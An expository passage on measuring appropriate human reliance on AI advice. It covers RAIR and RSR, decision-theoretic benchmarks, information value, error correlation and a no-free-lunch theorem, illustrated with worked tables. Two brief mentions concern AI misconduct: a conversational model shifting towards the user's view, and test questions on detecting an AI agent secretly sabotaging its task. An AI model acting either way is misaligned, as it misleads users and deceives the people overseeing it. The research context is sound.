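Because the AI is the better member here, this gain equals the complementarity effect, which is 0.60 × 15 − 0.30 × 20 = 3 for Team A and 8 − 9 = −1 for Team B. Schemmer and colleagues give this comparison as their test for complementarity, and it is sufficient when the AI is the better member. When the human is better, the team must also beat the human, which requires RAIR × CA to exceed (1 − RSR) × IA.

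Schemmer and colleagues then define appropriate reliance as any pair of ratios that produces complementarity, so whether reliance counts as appropriate depends on more than the person's behaviour. If Team A's human had received wrong advice on only 8 of the cases she first answered correctly, she could have had the same ratios, but the team would have gained 4.8 cases, lost 6 and fallen short of complementarity. The ratios themselves better describe how she used the advice.

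Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person classified 16 reviews, saw the AI's advice and could then revise their answers. About half also saw the words that had most influenced the AI.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| RSR | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.5% | 53.9% |
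| Accuracy of final answers | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Trust rating (out of 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The rise in RAIR was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the fall in RSR could easily have been due to chance. Trust hardly changed, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the change in behaviour.

Participants in the first group switched to right advice 30% of the time and to wrong advice 28% of the time, so they mostly kept their first answers whatever the AI advised. Their RSR of 0.72 is therefore little evidence that they could recognise wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues interpret it that way. In the group that saw highlighted words, the rates were 39% and 31%. This wider gap is some evidence that the highlighting helped people choose which advice to follow, and the change in accuracy from first to final answer was also significantly better in this group. Neither group achieved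 complementarity.

### Different definitions of over-reliance

Other researchers use different denominators. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, measure over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that people's final answers match, including cases where the person would have made the same mistake alone. Raees and Papangelis's formula counts right first answers changed to wrong ones, but divides by all cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, including those where the AI was right.

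| Over-reliance as a share of | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong advice | 11/20 = 55% | 12/20 = 60% |
| Wrong advice that met a right first answer (1 − RSR) | 6/15 = 40% | 7/15 = 47% |
| All first disagreements | 6/35 = 17% | 7/35 = 20% |

A paper could therefore correctly report Team A's over-reliance as 17%, 40% or 55%, depending on the denominator. Under-reliance varies in the same way. Team A rejected correct advice 6 times, which is 30% of the cases where it needed that advice but only 7.5% of all cases where the advice was correct. Readers need to know the denominators before they can compare rates from two studies.

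Schemmer and colleagues leave out shared mistakes for an ethical reason. They think it matters whether an AI led a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis or merely failed to correct a wrong one. The patient is equally badly off in both cases, however, so a hospital would also want to know about the shared mistakes.

### Cases that the ratios cannot count

RAIR and RSR leave out 65 of the 100 cases in the example. Neither ratio changes when the human fails to check a wrong answer that she and the AI agree on, or when the team finds a right answer that both had missed.

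Like the weight of advice, both ratios require a human-first protocol. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants were asked for a first answer in at least one experiment. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that committing to a first answer made participants reluctant to change it, which would help explain the low RAIR. They suggest that researchers who use an AI-first protocol could predict each first answer from the answers of people who worked without AI, though the result would only be approximate.

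RSR is also hard to estimate when the AI is accurate, because only cases where the AI is wrong can count towards it. If the AI is right on 98 of 100 cases, at most two can count. Even with 15 such cases, Team A's RSR has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.36 to 0.80, which includes Team B's 0.53.

To get enough cases to count, researchers often show people more AI errors than they would normally see. The AI in the hotel review experiment was 86% accurate overall, but Schemmer and colleagues chose 8 reviews that it classified correctly and 8 that it got wrong. People's first answers were right just over half the time, so each person's ratios were still based on only about four reviews each. People may also treat an AI that is wrong half the time differently from one that is wrong once in 50 cases, so results from a study with many AI errors may not apply to normal use.

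### Class imbalance

The ratios also depend on which errors the AI makes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of class imbalance, where some outcomes are much rarer than others in the data an AI learns from. The researchers generated artificial patients with a common cold, influenza or dengue fever and trained two models on them. One learned from equal numbers of patients with each disease. The other learned from data in which about 90% of the patients had dengue, so it diagnosed dengue too often.

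The researchers then selected 30 correct and 30 incorrect predictions from each model, so both models were 50% accurate on the cases participants saw. Forty-six people in the United Kingdom diagnosed 120 patients, 60 with each model, and gave an answer for each patient before and after seeing the advice.

| | Balanced model | Unbalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| RSR | 0.58 | 0.75 |
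| People above one third on both ratios | 20 of 46 | 0 of 46 |

People kept more of their right answers with the unbalanced model, abandoning 25% of them, but they rarely accepted correct advice and corrected only 12% of their wrong answers. Both models were equally accurate, so the difference must come from the pattern of their advice.

Under-reliance may be an unfair name for some of this behaviour. The instructions described dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases in Europe, but the patients shown with the unbalanced model included disproportionately many with dengue. People who rejected a dengue diagnosis were therefore sensibly using what they had been told, yet the score penalised them whenever the diagnosis was right. This illustrates a wider objection that these measures rely on hindsight to judge decisions.

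The experiment also suggests that a person's first answer may not show what they would think without AI. As people worked through the patients, they became more likely to choose dengue before seeing the advice if they had the unbalanced model, and less likely if they had the balanced one. By the later trials, the AI had already influenced people's first answers, even though the ratios depend on those answers being independent of it.

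### Early experiments on explanations and forced pauses

Many designers hoped that explanations would reduce over-reliance, because people could reject advice when the reasons for it made no sense. The best-known tests of this idea date from 2020 and 2021, before general-purpose chatbots were widely used, and involved AI systems built or simulated for a single task.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran the experiment that Riedl and Weidmann later reanalysed. They had noticed that earlier studies that found explanations helpful used tasks where the AI was much better than people. In one such study, people judging hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that makes people follow a much better AI more often will tend to raise their scores, even if it doesn't help them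 spot its errors.

Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its advice, and the researchers compared giving explanations with showing only the AI's confidence. The explanations highlighted influential words in beer and book reviews, and gave short written arguments for law school admission questions. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so they produced no significant gain over showing confidence alone. The researchers also tried explaining the alternative answer whenever the AI was unsure, but this did not significantly improve the teams' scores either.

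To explain such results, Buçinca and colleagues suggested that people may treat the presence of an explanation as a general sign that the AI is competent, because checking every explanation takes effort. They tested cognitive forcing, or designing the task so that people have to think before they accept advice. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements.

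Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, others had to click a button to see the advice, answer first, or wait 30 seconds. Another condition had no AI. The results for identifying the ingredient were as follows.

| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
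| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but did not remove it, since people without AI still did far better on the questions where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy rose by only one point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a 19-point improvement on those would have added almost five points if people had done equally well on the rest. They must therefore have done slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% instead of 72%. Forcing seems to have replaced some over-reliance with under-reliance.

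The benefit was also smaller for the complete answer, which included the replacement. With forcing, people's complete answers matched wrong advice 26% of the time, compared with 30% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the advice was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work gave more correct complete answers with forcing (11%, compared with 2% without it). For other people, the increase from 3% to 6% could have been chance.

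Trust ratings averaged 3.91 out of 5 with immediate explanations and 3.72 with forcing, and this difference was not significant either. Measuring only trust would have missed the 16-point fall in over-reliance.

### Explanations from language models

Later studies have not settled whether explanations help. Raees and Papangelis reviewed studies of interventions that included explanations and forcing. Seven studies found that the interventions improved appropriate reliance, five found harm and six found no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited novices, although wrong advice can mislead doctors too. The results are mixed partly because an explanation can improve one kind of reliance and damage the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations based on features of the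 case, but to a lower RSR than no explanation.

Language models can produce fluent explanations for any answer, including a wrong one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers. When the model was wrong, participants' accuracy depended on what accompanied its answer:

| Shown with the model's wrong answer | Participants' accuracy |
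|---|---|
| Explanation only | 17.2% |
| Neither explanation nor sources | 21.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% |
| Sources only | 31.8% |

Participants spent more time on the task when they had sources, especially when the model was wrong. This fits the account by Buçinca and colleagues, since sources give people something to check, while an explanation may make them think they don't need to check. Even with sources alone, however, participants answered incorrectly on more than two thirds of the questions the model got wrong.

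A single score can make explanations look more useful than they are. In an experiment from November 2026, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could have been due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

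A score for appropriate reliance can rise without any improvement in judgment if the AI is usually right. Suppose an AI gives right advice on 80 of 100 cases, and an explanation makes people 5 percentage points more likely to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong. They will follow right advice in 4 more cases and wrong advice in 1 more, so the share of cases with appropriate reliance rises by 3 percentage points. Reporting the rates for right and wrong advice separately would show that people followed both more often.

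All of these measures treat advice as either right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a language model's answer may be partly correct or a matter of opinion. If a summary contains nine accurate statements and one invented one, accepting the whole text is partly correct reliance and partly over-reliance. A conversational model may also move towards the user's view, as one did in the trial by Everett and colleagues. This reduces the number of disagreements, which are the only cases RAIR and RSR can count.

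Some researchers look for signs of over-reliance in how people work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people used a model that the researchers had seeded with plausible misinformation to answer quiz questions, summarise articles and plan trips. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), people who over-relied heavily tended to skip the step of understanding the task, return to the model repeatedly and copy whole paragraphs. Some accepted false information even after hesitating over it. People who showed less over-reliance read the task carefully and looked for specific details.

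Researchers can observe these habits without asking people for a first answer, so they can study them in ordinary chatbot conversations. But copying a paragraph is a mistake only if the paragraph is wrong. The researchers in this experiment knew where the false statements were. An employer reviewing real conversations would have to check the model's answers before calling the same habits over-reliance.

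## Appropriate reliance judged by the information available

Suppose a radiologist follows advice that was 90% likely to be right, and it turns out to be wrong. Her decision counts as over-reliance under RAIR, RSR and similar measures because they are based on outcomes. Raees and Papangelis sort the 22 studies in their review into three views of reliance, all of which also depend on outcomes. An evaluator could instead judge her decision by whether she made the best use of the information she had.

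### The hindsight objection

The objection to outcome-based counts runs as follows:

1. A person deciding whether to follow advice can use only the information she has at that moment, such as the case itself, her own view of it, the advice, and what she knows of the AI's record.
2. She decides well if her choice has the best expected result on that information.
3. Suppose she and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, mistakes in either direction are equally costly, and her information makes the AI 90% likely to be right. Following the AI is then the best choice.
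4. In one such case in ten, the AI will still be wrong.
5. An outcome-based count classes her decision in that case as over-reliance.

The count therefore scores some good decisions as mistakes and some bad ones as correct. For example, if advice is right 90% of the time, a person who rejects it for no reason will be scored as correct one time in ten.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses two identical loan applications to illustrate the problem. The AI predicts that neither borrower will default, but one of them does. By the outcome-based definition, the lender should have accepted the AI's prediction for one application and rejected it for the other, although nothing distinguished them. Fok and Weld instead propose "strategy-graded" reliance, which is appropriate if the person follows the AI whenever she can expect it to do better than she would.

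The best choice also depends on how serious each mistake is. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* uses an example in which carrying an umbrella on a dry day loses 50 points and getting caught in the rain without one loses 100. If the chance of rain is 40%, carrying the umbrella loses 30 points on average and leaving it behind loses 40. Carrying it is the right decision, even though it will be unnecessary on 60% of such days.

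A hospital needs to know how often its patients receive wrong diagnoses, but that count does not measure the doctor's judgment. Someone who objects to the second premise because results are what matter has given a reason to count bad outcomes, which is compatible with the premise.

A harder question about the third premise is what information the 90% should be based on. If a person knows only the AI's overall record, her best policy is to always follow it or always ignore it, and neither policy can outperform the better of the two. Fok and Weld point out that she can do better if she recognises the cases where the AI tends to fail. Experienced photographers, for example, override a camera's automatic exposure in snow.

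### The rational benchmark

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this idea into a calculation. They treat the final decision as a choice between the human's own answer and the AI's, and define the following quantities:

- The payoff is the score for a final answer, such as one point if it is correct.
- The signals are what the person can see before choosing: the case, her own first answer and the AI's answer.
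- The rational baseline, R₀, is the best average payoff available without looking at the signals, by always choosing the human or always choosing the AI. It equals the better member's score.
- The rational benchmark, R, is the average payoff of an ideal agent who sees the signals, knows how likely each answer is to be right given those signals, and picks the better one.
- The reliance level is the switch rate under another name.
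- The mis-reliant benchmark, Rₘ, is the best average payoff that the ideal agent could achieve at the person's own reliance level.

If B is the average payoff that the person actually achieves, the loss splits into two parts:

- Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)
- Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. Dividing each loss by R − R₀ gives its share of the most that teamwork could add.

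On this account, a person over-relies if her reliance level is higher than the ideal agent's and under-relies if it is lower. The terms describe her overall rate of reliance rather than single decisions. Guo and colleagues measure the loss in payoff instead of the gap between the two rates, because the gap can be misleading. If the human and the AI are both guessing, every reliance level does equally well, so even a large gap does not reduce the payoff.

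### The 100 cases with a visible cue

Suppose that in the 35 disagreements from the worked example, some of the images are visibly blurred, and the AI reads blurred images badly.

| | AI right | Human right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp image | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| Blurred image | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The best policy is to follow the AI on sharp images and the human on blurred ones. It scores 60 + 18 + 8 = 86, 6 more than the AI alone. Its reliance level is 25/35, or 71%.

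Team A followed the AI 20 times, a reliance level of 57%, so it under-relied. The best way to follow the AI 20 times is to do so only on sharp images. The AI would then give an expected 20 × 0.72 = 14.4 correct answers, and the human would give 5 × 0.28 = 1.4 on the other five sharp images and 8 on the blurred ones. With the 60 easy cases, the expected total is 83.8. Team A's reliance loss is therefore 86 − 83.8 = 2.2 cases, and its discrimination loss is 83.8 − 83 = 0.8 cases. These losses are 37% and 13% of the possible gain of 6 cases.

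| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times it followed the AI | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Score | 83 | 79 | 71 |
| Best score at that rate | 83.8 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| Reliance loss, in cases | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Discrimination loss, in cases | 0.8 | 3.9 | 12.8 |

Team A would gain most from following the AI more often. Team C follows the AI as often as Team A does, but on the wrong cases, and needs to learn to recognise those cases. Team A's 0.8 is too small to show any fault in its choices, because someone who used the cue perfectly but followed the AI on a random 20 of the 25 sharp images would have a 56% chance of scoring 83 or less.

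The best policy looks much worse when graded by outcomes. Its RAIR is 18/20 = 0.90, but its RSR is only 8/15 = 0.53, because it requires following the AI on the seven sharp images that the AI misread. By this count, a user who follows the policy perfectly over-relies in 47% of the cases where her first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong, compared with 40% for Team A. She could avoid this only by knowing which sharp images the AI had misread, which she can't tell from what she sees.

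It is a mistake to treat an RSR of 1 as the target, but the two ratios together still rank the policies correctly. They add up to 1.43 for the best policy and 1.30 for Team A, and the formula for the team's gain over the AI correctly gives 6 and 3.

### Re-analysis of three experiments

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to three published experiments. The first was Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, where the AI was far more accurate than people. The ideal agent scored only slightly higher than the AI alone, so there was almost no room for complementarity. The mis-reliant benchmark was below the AI's score in every condition. Participants followed the AI so rarely that, even if they had chosen perfectly when to follow it at that same rate, they would have scored lower than the AI alone.

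Participants did better when Lai and Tan told them the AI's accuracy than when they saw a heatmap of influential words. Reliance loss was similar in both conditions, but discrimination loss was smaller with the accuracy figure. Guo and colleagues suggest that the figure helped people recognise when the AI was the better choice. But the figure was the same for every review, so it could help with individual cases only if people weighed it against their own confidence in each one.

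On the law school admission questions from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, teams beat the baseline but closed only a small part of the gap to the benchmark. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they increased over-reliance. Participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal agent would have, but this caused little of the loss, almost all of which came from poor discrimination. Persuading people to trust the AI less in general would therefore have helped very little, because they needed help recognising the questions on which it was wrong.

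In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between participants who made a prediction before seeing the AI's advice (human-first) and those who saw the advice from the start (AI-first). The re-analysis found that the human-first group had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought people closer to the right rate of following the advice without improving their choice of when to follow it.

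The calculation by Guo and colleagues has a weakness that affects their main finding. They scored the ideal agent by treating the frequencies in the experimental data as the true probabilities. If every case is unique, as with long texts, the ideal agent then knows which answer was right each time. It would score 95 on the 100 cases, and the benchmark would depend on hindsight after all. Team A followed the AI 20 times, as often as the AI was right in disagreements, so its reliance loss would be zero and its discrimination loss 12. The method can therefore make poor discrimination look like the only problem. Guo and colleagues checked for this by grouping similar cases with a clustering algorithm and repeating the analysis. Discrimination remained the main source of loss in the data from Bansal and colleagues, which makes that finding more credible.

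### The value of information

The benchmark shows how much a team loses, but not which information it failed to use. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, look for the missing information by giving people's decisions to the ideal agent as a signal. If people have used a cue, their decisions should reflect it, and the agent will gain little from seeing the cue as well. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities*, by the same group, calls this gain the agent-complementary information value:

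ACIV(V; D) = R(D and V) − R(D)

Here D is a set of decisions, V is the extra information, and R is the ideal agent's average payoff given the signals in brackets. In the 100 cases, an agent who sees only the AI's answers scores 80. Adding the human's answers alone does not raise the score, because the AI is still more likely to be right in an average disagreement. Adding both the human's answers and the blur cue raises it by 6. Because signals can be worth more in combination, the researchers use the Shapley value, which averages each cue's contribution over all combinations of the others.

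They applied the measure to an existing experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes, with help from an AI that was about 65% accurate. Of seven features hand-labelled by the original researchers, knowing whether a face flickered would have added the most to people's decisions and the least to the AI's. The AI's predictions therefore already reflected the flicker, which people had largely missed. Showing people the AI's predictions only partly closed this gap.

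The later paper compares the total value of each set of decisions with that of all the available information. The AI's predictions provided about 65% of the available value, people's unaided decisions about 15%, and the decisions people made with the AI about 30%. The ideal agent interprets each set of decisions in the best possible way, so a general habit of exaggerating probabilities can't explain why people with the AI reached only 30%. They saw the AI's predictions, but their decisions left out much of the information in them.

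If this measure works, it should help an organisation choose an AI for its staff. Amin and colleagues make the theoretical case with a mathematical model in which making an AI better at what an expert already knows can raise its accuracy but adds almost nothing to what she can achieve with it. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities* tested the idea on 421 people who estimated house prices before and after seeing an AI's estimate. The researchers disguised two of six facts about each house so that people could not interpret them. One AI used all six facts, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data so that both had an average error of about 14%. The first AI's complementary information was worth 4.6 percentage points of error, compared with 2.0 for the second.

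| | AI with all six facts | AI with four facts |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in people's error, all conditions | 6.24 points | 5.96 points |
| Reduction with the new explanation | 6.94 points | 5.31 points |

The new explanation highlighted the facts that gave the AI information missing from people's own estimates. With the six-fact AI, it beat a standard explanation (5.88 points) and no explanation (5.96).

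The overall difference between the two AIs is small and seems to come entirely from the new explanation. If the groups were of similar size, the four-fact AI must have reduced error by about 6.3 points in the other two conditions, slightly more than the six-fact AI did. Extra information in an AI's advice therefore did not help people until the new explanation showed them where it was. The experiment also guaranteed that the first AI had information people didn't, and the researchers call for tests in real workplaces. *ComplLLM* (2026) extends the approach by training language models to search text for useful signals that were not used in existing decisions, and to explain them.

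### Unknown payoffs and uninformed participants

Calculating the benchmark requires specifying a payoff, and changing the payoff can change whether the same reliance counts as appropriate. Suppose that in all 35 disagreements the AI reports a disease and the human does not. If a missed disease is as bad as a false alarm, the best policy follows the AI only on the 25 sharp images. If a missed disease is five times as bad, the best policy reports a disease whenever its probability exceeds one in six. The probability of disease on the blurred images is 20%, so the best policy now follows the AI in all 35 cases, and someone who followed it only 25 times would be under-relying.

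In *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, Jessica Hullman (2025) replies that anyone who evaluates decisions assumes some payoff, whether or not they state it. Outcome-based counts, for example, usually treat all errors as equally bad. She recommends trying several plausible payoffs and comparing the results. Analysts can also use her group's later framework to check whether one AI's information is more valuable than another's under every payoff that rewards honest probabilities. If it isn't, the ranking depends on the payoff, and they have to defend the one they choose.

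Critics also object that people don't reason like ideal agents. Hullman answers that the benchmark is an upper limit for comparison and does not describe how people think. This answer is persuasive when researchers use the benchmark to measure room for improvement, but less so when they use it to conclude that people reasoned badly, because participants may not have had the information the ideal agent uses.

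*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Its framework applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in every condition. A typical shortcoming was to tell participants how accurate the AI had been in earlier tests, then show them cases on which its accuracy was different. The hotel review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, for instance, contained far more AI errors than the AI's overall accuracy implied. A participant who knew that accuracy would have had good reason to follow advice that turned out to be wrong, and the experiment would have counted this against her.

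Hullman and colleagues list four ways a well-informed person can lose payoff: starting from the wrong base rate, misreading the signals, updating beliefs incorrectly, or choosing the wrong action given those beliefs. If participants never received the information they needed, researchers can't distinguish these errors from reasonable guesses about a task the researchers left unclear. They can still show that an AI raised accuracy, but not that people decided badly.

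This limits the re-analyses by Guo and colleagues too. Lai and Tan told participants the AI's accuracy in only one of the five conditions that the re-analysis covered. In the others, participants could not directly know how accurate the AI was, so their reluctance to follow it hurt their performance but was not necessarily irrational.

### Cues that the analyst did not record

An expert may notice things that are not recorded in the data, such as a patient's manner or a smell. The calculated losses then depend on which signals the analyst included, as Team A's results show.

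| Signals given to the ideal agent | Benchmark | Best score at Team A's rate | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the two answers differ | 80 | 77.9 | 2.1 | −5.1 |
| The blur cue as well | 86 | 83.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Enough detail to identify every case | 95 | 95 | 0 | 12 |

A negative discrimination loss means the team did better than the ideal agent could with the recorded signals. This suggests that the human was using information the analyst had left out, although here choosing 20 disagreements at random would do as well as Team A about 8% of the time. A positive loss is harder to interpret, because missing signals make the benchmark too low, which can hide mistakes.

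Hullman and colleagues propose including the human's own first prediction among the signals, as the framework by Guo and colleagues does. Anything the person noticed can then count if it influenced that prediction. A probability or confidence rating would work better than a yes or no, which reveals little about what the person noticed. The first prediction also cannot reflect anything they notice only after the advice prompts them to look again. Researchers can test separately whether experts really have extra information.

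Even with complete signals, discrimination loss can have different causes. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a person may misjudge either the AI's chances of being right or her own. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) separated these two errors in an online fact-checking experiment, using a method that does not require a detailed model of how people decide. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment rather than because they doubted the AI. Telling such people that the AI is reliable would therefore address only the less important cause.

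The recorded outcome may also differ from what the expert is trying to judge. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu, in *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, note that people reason about broad questions such as creditworthiness or disease, while AI models predict narrow outcomes. The value-of-information researchers had this problem when they compared AI models with radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays, using the results of two blood tests as the truth. Their measure gives a report no credit for describing a fracture or a tumour that has no bearing on either blood test. Outcome-based counts have the same defect, since they depend on the same record of what was true.

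## Conditions under which complementarity is possible

A team that chooses between its two members' answers can beat the better member only if the weaker one is sometimes right where the better one is wrong, and a person or rule recognises enough of those cases. Mathematical work on both requirements shows why two accurate members don't necessarily make a more accurate team.

### Error correlation

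In the running example of 100 cases, the human is wrong on 25 and the AI on 20. If their errors are unrelated, the expected overlap is 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of the cases. This matches the example, where the ceiling for perfect selection is 95. If they shared 15 errors instead, with the same individual scores, the ceiling would fall to 85.

The usual measure of this overlap is the correlation φ between the two sets of errors. If e_H and e_AI are the error rates of the human and the AI, then

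φ = (share of cases where both are wrong − e_H × e_AI) / √(e_H(1 − e_H) × e_AI(1 − e_AI))

With 15 shared errors, φ = (0.15 − 0.05) / √(0.25 × 0.75 × 0.20 × 0.80) = 0.58.

| Shared errors | Correlation | Only human right | Only AI right | Ceiling | Disagreements the team must get right to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.29 | 20 | 25 | 100 | 26 of 45 (58%) |
| 5 | 0 | 15 | 20 | 95 | 21 of 35 (60%) |
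| 15 | 0.58 | 5 | 10 | 85 | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0 | 5 | 80 | Impossible |

A higher correlation between human and AI errors leaves the team with fewer errors it can correct, and the team must choose more accurately when the human and the AI disagree.

In practice, team members' errors usually overlap to some extent. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of human raters and those of an AI model, compared with 0.60 between two models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. The ceiling was 78.1% to 79.1% when a model was paired with people, compared with 74.9% when the two models were paired. People were therefore a more useful second opinion than another model, even though their errors were far from independent of the AI's.

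The ceiling also depends on each member's accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared the majority answers of human raters with those of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on 952 questions. Both were right on 390, only the AI on 266, only the humans on 85 and neither on 211. The correlation between human and AI correctness was just 0.28, but choosing the right answer whenever either side had it would have added only 8.9 points to the AI's 68.9%, because the humans were right only half the time. The best rule the researchers tried gained 0.4 points.

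A high ceiling can also overstate the room for improvement. Two people who answer yes-or-no questions by tossing separate coins will both be wrong a quarter of the time, so their ceiling is 75%. No way of combining their answers would get near it, because nothing distinguishes the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the most room for improvement was on 64 questions about whether an AI agent was secretly sabotaging its task. People were right on 42.2% of these and the AI on 57.8%, with a ceiling of 79.7%. Both scores are close to guessing, so some of that room is probably due to luck.

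AI advice can make people's errors more correlated with the AI's. In the study by Shi and colleagues, some raters saw Sonnet's three most likely answers, in random order and with a short rationale for each, before they answered. Their overall accuracy was 61.7%, close to the 62.5% of unaided raters. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy was only 20.6%, compared with 36.7% for unaided raters, while on the others it was 7.3 points higher. The share of all questions on which only the humans were right was therefore about 7% with advice, compared with 12.7% without it. This is a reason to collect human answers before showing people the AI's if the two will be combined by a rule.

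For numerical estimates, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) gives conditions under which adding an AI's signal to a person's estimate is sure to improve it, even when the exact relationship between the two is unknown. If their errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the AI's signal only has to track the truth to some minimum degree. If the errors are positively correlated, the AI must be more informative and the person less precise, in proportion to the correlation. These conditions guarantee augmentation, not complementarity, because they compare the combined estimate only with the person's own.

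Amin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about people who treat the AI's advice as independent of what they already know. If less than half of the relevant information overlaps, the team is complementary with any AI that isn't good enough to do better alone. With more overlap, a weak AI makes people worse, because they count the same evidence twice and gain little from its advice. Only AIs in a middle range of ability then produce complementarity, and this range shrinks to nothing as the overlap grows.

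### The no-free-lunch theorem

Combining a human's and an AI's predictions can reduce accuracy even when both give well-calibrated probabilities. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no sensible combination rule, such as averaging the two probabilities, is guaranteed to avoid this.

The theorem applies to teams of two or more calibrated members predicting a yes-or-no outcome. A collaboration strategy is a fixed rule that turns the members' probabilities into a yes or a no. A strategy is reliable if it is never less accurate than the *least* accurate member, whatever the cases are like. This is a much weaker demand than complementarity. Under the theorem, every reliable strategy always follows the same member, except that it may answer either way when that member gives a probability of exactly 50%, and it may depart from that member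 when another is completely certain.

A small example, built with the method in their proof, shows how averaging fails. These 100 cases are separate from the running example.

| Cases | Truth | Human's probability | AI's probability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 75% | 33% | 54% |
| 30 | Yes | 75% | 100% | 88% |
| 5 | Yes | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | No | 33% | 75% | 54% |
| 30 | Yes | 100% | 75% | 88% |
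| 5 | Yes | 33% | 100% | 67% |
| 10 | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The human gives a 75% probability of yes in 40 cases, and the answer is yes in 30 of them. She gives a probability of one third in 15 cases, and the answer is yes in 5. She is calibrated, and so is the AI. Each is wrong on 15 cases and scores 85. Averaging their probabilities gives the wrong answer in all 20 cases where the answer is no, so it scores 80. Following whichever member is more confident also scores 80.

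A member's calibration holds only on average. For example, if the answer is never yes when the human says 75% and the AI says 33%, the human's 75% is badly wrong in those cases, even if the human is calibrated overall. Detecting this error requires examining both members' predictions together, since it can't be found from either member's record alone.

The sceptical rule, which answers yes only if both members do, would score 90 here, but the proof shows how to construct other cases where it fails. A rule that does not always follow the human must overrule her at some pair of human and AI probabilities. Peng and colleagues construct cases in which this pair appears only when the rule is wrong, then add cases with the opposite outcome until both members are calibrated. On this set, the rule does worse than the human and no better than the AI. If the rule also sometimes overrules the AI, a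 similar set makes it do worse than the AI. When the two sets are mixed, the rule does worse than both members.

Certainty is an exception, because when a calibrated member gives a probability of 100%, the answer is always yes, whatever the other member says. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one member decide and the other step in only to correct obvious mistakes. A probability of 95% is not enough, since the two members may disagree in exactly the 5% of cases where the answer is no. The guarantee also requires that a member who claims certainty is never wrong, a standard few doctors or AI systems could meet.

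The theorem rules out a guarantee of complementarity that covers every possible pattern of errors. It does not show that complementarity is impossible or even rare, because a real team faces only one pattern at a time. If the members' errors are known to be independent, combining their predictions can be safe. For example, if three jurors are each independently right 70% of the time, their majority verdict is right 78% of the time. A team can also learn from past cases how its members err together. In the example above, someone with enough records would notice that the answer is always no when one member gives 75% and the other gives 33%, and would score 100. Bayesian methods of combining predictions and rules that learn when to defer both depend on such records.

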